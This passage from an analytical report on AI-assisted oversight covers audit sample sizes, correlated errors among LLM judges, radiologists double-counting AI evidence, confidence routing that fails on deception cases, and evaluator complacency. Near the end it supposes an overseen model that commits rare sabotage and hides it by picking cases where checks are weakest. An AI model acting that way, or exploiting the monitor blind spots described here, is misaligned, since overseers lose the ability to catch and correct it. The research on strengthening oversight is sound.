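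An audit gives a much less precise estimate of the assistant's error rate on flawed outputs, which can be far higher than its overall error rate. If 10% of outputs are flawed, a sample of 300 contains about 30 flawed ones. If the assistant missed 12 of those, its true miss rate could be from 23% to 59%, a range that includes the 33% break-even rate. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way would take about 900 audited outputs.

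Auditors make mistakes too. On a yes-or-no judgement, each wrong label changes the assistant's error count by at most one, so if at most 2% of the labels are wrong, the assistant's true error rate in the sample is within two percentage points of the measured rate. The 2% figure itself needs evidence. Where experts can't tell good work from bad, an audit measures how often the assistant disagrees with them, and there may be no way to turn that into an error rate.

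Disagreement between AI judges sets a lower bound on their error rates, even without labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logic to find every evaluation of a group of judges that is consistent with their answers, including those in which their errors are correlated. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one judge is wrong on 10% of questions or more. Their error rates could be much higher, because both could also be wrong on every question where they agree. This kind of check can therefore reveal that an assistant is too unreliable to use, but not that it is reliable enough.

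An organisation that used a second AI for the audit would probably get an estimate of *p* that was too low. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tried something similar by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against real reference answers, so the organisation would still need human labels.

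### Mistakes the two AIs share

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and so did accurate models that shared neither.

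Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and even people who had never met might both choose it. But for oversight, it makes little difference whether two models share a mistake because of similar training or because the question is misleading, since the second model fails to catch the first model's mistake in both cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for this:

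**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 81.3%. If their observed agreement is 88%, CAPA is 0.36. CAPA is zero when the models agree only as often as independent models would, and one when they always agree.

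The team then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

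Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They could not make a model less similar without also making it less capable, so they don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the bias in judges.

Newer models fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (interval 0.42 to 0.68). At that correlation, when one model picks the wrong answer, another also does so about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, three such judges provide about as much information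 as 1.4 independent ones.

An invented example shows how this affects the break-even calculation. An overseen model answers yes-or-no questions and gets 10% of them wrong. Its critic would also get 10% wrong if it answered them alone, and it approves any answer that matches its own.

| Critic's error rate | On sound outputs | On flawed outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
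| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 4% | 60% | 10% |

The overall error rate is 10% in both rows, so an audit that measured only *p* would find no difference between the two critics. If the gain is 15 points and the loss is 30, evaluators catch about 10 more flaws per hundred with the first critic than they would alone, and 12 fewer with the second.

The correlation among these frontier judges may be partly an artefact of wrong reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 5% of questions, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. The judges would then seem about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong reference answers had only a small effect, but they tested this on older, weaker judges that were wrong on more than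 a third of questions, so a few bad reference answers would account for only a small share of the apparent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause and says that its data can't separate this cause from the others.

Using a critic from another company seems to offer little protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a vote that included them was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three frontier models (91.5% against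 93.3%).

A better reply to the problem of shared errors is that a critic can check its beliefs against outside evidence. OpenAI's code reviewer can run the code, and a fact-checker can look up a date. Faulty code can fail a test even if both models believe it works. The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment could use only their own knowledge, so the results probably overstate the problem for work that an AI can check in this way. They are more worrying for judgements of intent or quality, where no such test exists.

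### Counting the same evidence twice

The evaluator may also share the assistant's mistakes. If both have read the same misleading web page, the evaluator may take their agreement as confirmation, even though it adds no evidence.

The best test of this comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 180 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each disease. Few of these diseases have a definitive test, so the team based its reference answers on the assessments of five experienced specialists.

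The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas clinical history did slightly. The predictions improved readings when the radiologist had been unsure, but made them worse when the radiologist had been nearly certain that the disease was absent.

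To find out why, the team compared each radiologist's estimate with the one that a perfect reasoner would have reached from the same information. Their model describes how people combine the two sources, using log-odds:

**log-odds with AI = constant + *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × own log-odds**

For a perfect reasoner, the constant is zero and *b* and *d* are both one. The estimates were 0.29 for *b* and 1.10 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they should have and gave their own about the right weight.

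A perfect reasoner would also count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists' readings overlapped heavily with the AI's because both came from the same image. But the model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour was one in which they treated the two as independent.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is an 80% chance of disease. The AI's estimate is also 80%, based entirely on the same shadow. The right estimate is still 80%. Someone who started from even odds and treated the two estimates as independent would multiply four-to-one odds by four-to-one odds and get 94%. Even giving the AI's estimate the low weight of 0.29 would raise the result to 86%.

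Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI can't, by itself, make decisions worse on average, because people who only underweight it still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can make decisions worse, and the team considers this the main reason the radiologists did not reliably benefit. A later version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors again.

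This seems to contradict the studies in which people followed AI advice too readily. The form of the advice may explain the difference, because a probability of 70% leaves more room for doubt than a verdict does. The team also sorted cases by the AI's confidence rather than by whether it was right, so the published results don't provide a conditional loss to compare with the other studies. The estimates depend on the model describing roughly how radiologists think, and it explains about half of the variation in their answers.

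A measured break-even rate already includes these errors of reasoning, because *g* and *l* come from what people did. But both depend on how much the evaluator's mistakes overlap with the assistant's in that study. The table applies the switching rates from Berger and colleagues' data, 34% towards right advice and 20% towards wrong advice, to two invented evaluators. Each is right about 70% of the time alone and works with an assistant that is wrong on 10% of cases.

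| Evaluator | Right alone, assistant right | Right alone, assistant wrong | Break-even rate | Assistant errors caught with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 70% | 70% | 42% | 56% |
| Shared mistakes | 75% | 30% | 59% | 24% |

The evaluator who shares the assistant's mistakes has the higher break-even rate, because bad advice has fewer right answers to change. That evaluator is also a much worse check on the assistant. A high break-even rate can therefore mean either that the help is safe or that the evaluator would have missed the errors without it. Only the evaluator's unassisted accuracy on cases the assistant gets wrong can distinguish the two.

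### Choosing cases by the AI's confidence

Confidence-based routing is designed to change *p*, so anyone using a break-even rate for a routed system has to compare it with the assistant's error rate on the cases people see. For Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, that error rate was 40% rather than 12%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of how well an AI's confidence tracks whether it is right. It is the chance that the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that the AI was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 means that its confidence distinguishes them no better than chance.

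Xu and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini's confidence in many ways and calculated an AUROC for each, to see how well it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best method reached 0.81 on the full benchmark. On 306 items where the model had to decide whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, every method scored about 0.50. The model was wrong on 23% of those items, and its confidence did not help identify which ones.

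The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The "full benchmark" in that comparison has 191 items, the same number as the team's low-confidence subset, and the model was right on 40% of them. The items also come from eight data sets of very different difficulty. A model that is less confident on the harder sets could score well even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a set. Some of the deception labels are also debatable, such as those for agents that attempted sabotage and failed.

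Even so, with a score of 0.50, routing items by confidence would be no better than choosing them at random. Out of 1,000 such items, the model would be wrong on about 232. Sending people the 15% with the lowest confidence would give them about 35 of those errors and leave 197 with the AI. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, the least confident 15% of sentences contained almost half of the errors. Recalibrating the confidence scores would not help, because it changes what each confidence level means but not the order in which the answers rank.

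The failure also occurs where human help could be most useful. One of the three deception data sets was the only one in the benchmark where a majority vote of people was more accurate than the model, though only slightly (83.3% against 81.7%). People tended to notice manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for other signals, such as the output of probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is confidently wrong. A laboratory could also send people a random sample in addition to the low-confidence cases, which would catch few errors but help estimate how many there are.

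In the radiology experiment, AI predictions improved readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. A routed system sends people only the uncertain cases, where predictions did the most harm, so a gain and loss measured on an ordinary mix of cases could be badly wrong for the routed ones. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases were best given either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. That needn't rule out every form of help, since quotations without a verdict did no detectable harm to fact-checkers on sentences where the AI was unsure.

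### A better assistant and a less watchful evaluator

So far, the loss has been a fixed number multiplied by *p*, but it may itself depend on *p*. Evaluators have a reason to keep checking if they catch the assistant's mistakes every day, but may stop if they haven't seen one for a month. They also change in other ways. A display of verdicts did not clearly lower fact-checkers' accuracy at first, but began to do so once they were practised.

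The radiographers came to trust their error-prone AI less, and the clinician agreed with GPT-4 less often after a warning. If people become more careful when errors are common, they probably become less careful when errors are rare. This evidence is indirect, and neither result shows how large the effect would be at the error rates of a good assistant.

If the effect is large enough, a better assistant could lower *p*, raise *l* and leave everyone worse off. In the table, as in the earlier example, an evaluator working alone is right on 75% of the cases the assistant gets right and 65% of the cases it gets wrong.

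| Invented assistant | Error rate | Accuracy when it is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall accuracy | Errors let through per 1,000 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 90% | 35% | 84.5% | 65 | 33% |
| Improved, same watchfulness | 8% | 90% | 35% | 85.6% | 52 | 33% |
| Improved, less watchfulness | 8% | 90% | 10% | 83.6% | 72 | 21% |
| Much improved, no errors caught | 5% | 90% | 0% | 85.5% | 50 | 19% |

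In the third row, the assistant makes a fifth fewer errors, but evaluators catch so few of them that more get through than before. An organisation might not notice, because less watchful evaluators would probably also overturn fewer correct verdicts. If their accuracy on those rose from 90% to 92%, overall accuracy would be 85.4%, higher than with the current assistant, even though 72 errors would still get through.

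As the last row shows, evaluators can't let through more of the assistant's errors than it makes. The current assistant's errors get past them in 6.5% of cases, so fewer would get through with any assistant that errs in less than 6.5% of cases, even if nobody checked its work. Complacency can therefore cancel out a small improvement in the assistant but not a large one, unless the remaining errors are more harmful.

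Wrong answers may well be harder to spot in real oversight, because training models on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing. That would raise *l* even if the models were wrong no more often.

To measure how evaluators' watchfulness depends on the assistant's error rate, researchers could show two groups the same 50 wrong verdicts, mixed with 75 right verdicts for one group (a 40% error rate) and 450 for the other (10%). Any difference in accuracy on the 50 shared cases would come from both the error rate and the amount of other work, so sessions would also need to have the same number of cases in both groups. The second group would have to make four times as many judgements, which gives researchers with limited budgets a reason to use high error rates.

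### Rare, severe failures

The formula with *c* gives every case where the assistant is wrong the same weight for harm. In AI oversight, though, most errors might be trivial while one in many thousands is sabotage.

If evaluators judge 100,000 outputs and the invented assistant is wrong about 10% of them, its help raises their accuracy by 10.5 points, so they make 10,500 fewer mistakes in total. If five of the outputs contain sabotage, the assistant misses all five, and its reassurance lowers the evaluator's chance of catching each one from 65% to 35%, then on average 1.5 more acts of sabotage get through. The help does net harm if each of these is more than 7,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. A hidden flaw in the code that controls a laboratory's security might be that much worse, though it would be absurd to say so of a misleading sentence in a chatbot's answer.

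No ordinary experiment could detect sabotage at a rate of five in 100,000 outputs, because a study with 100 cases would almost certainly contain none. If experts audit 300 outputs and find no severe failure, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of severe failures is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of five in 100,000 would take about 60,000 checked outputs, and the experts would have to recognise sabotage when they saw it. A model that hid its sabotage would also choose the cases where evaluators and their assistant were weakest, so its past record might be a poor guide to its future behaviour.

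Severe failures need their own measurements. Researchers can plant them, as they plant bugs in code, and estimate the gain and loss from the assistant's help separately for that group. This would show whether the help makes evaluators better or worse at catching the kinds of sabotage researchers can think of, though not how often real sabotage happens. If the help makes evaluators worse, a laboratory could keep it for routine work and have someone check the most dangerous outputs without it.

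### Results from superseded models

Much of the evidence on AI oversight comes from models that laboratories have since replaced. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Recchia and colleagues' participants questioned GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Goel and colleagues' judges were Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models. The X-ray algorithm in the radiology experiment dates from 2019.

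The error rates in those studies are out of date, and so is any conclusion that depends on them. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same fact-checking task, which would put its error rate further below the level at which assisted people beat the AI alone. As models improve, studies are therefore likely to find more often that people do worse than they would by accepting every answer.

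Conclusions about how people respond to wrong advice should last longer. In several of the clinical experiments, the AI was fictitious and the researchers wrote the advice themselves, so newer models can't make the results obsolete. The quality of the wrong advice could still change. People who followed a clumsy argument from an older model would presumably follow a better one at least as often, which suggests that the older studies understate the loss. But newer models may also cite their sources more accurately or admit doubt more often, which could reduce the loss.

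The work on shared errors has held up best, since Hossain and colleagues found with 2026 models what Goel and colleagues had predicted from older ones. The confidence result is the least secure because it comes from a single small model, GPT-5-mini, and a larger model's confidence might be a better sign of whether it has been deceived. Anyone who plans to route deception cases by confidence can test this on a few hundred of their own labelled transcripts.
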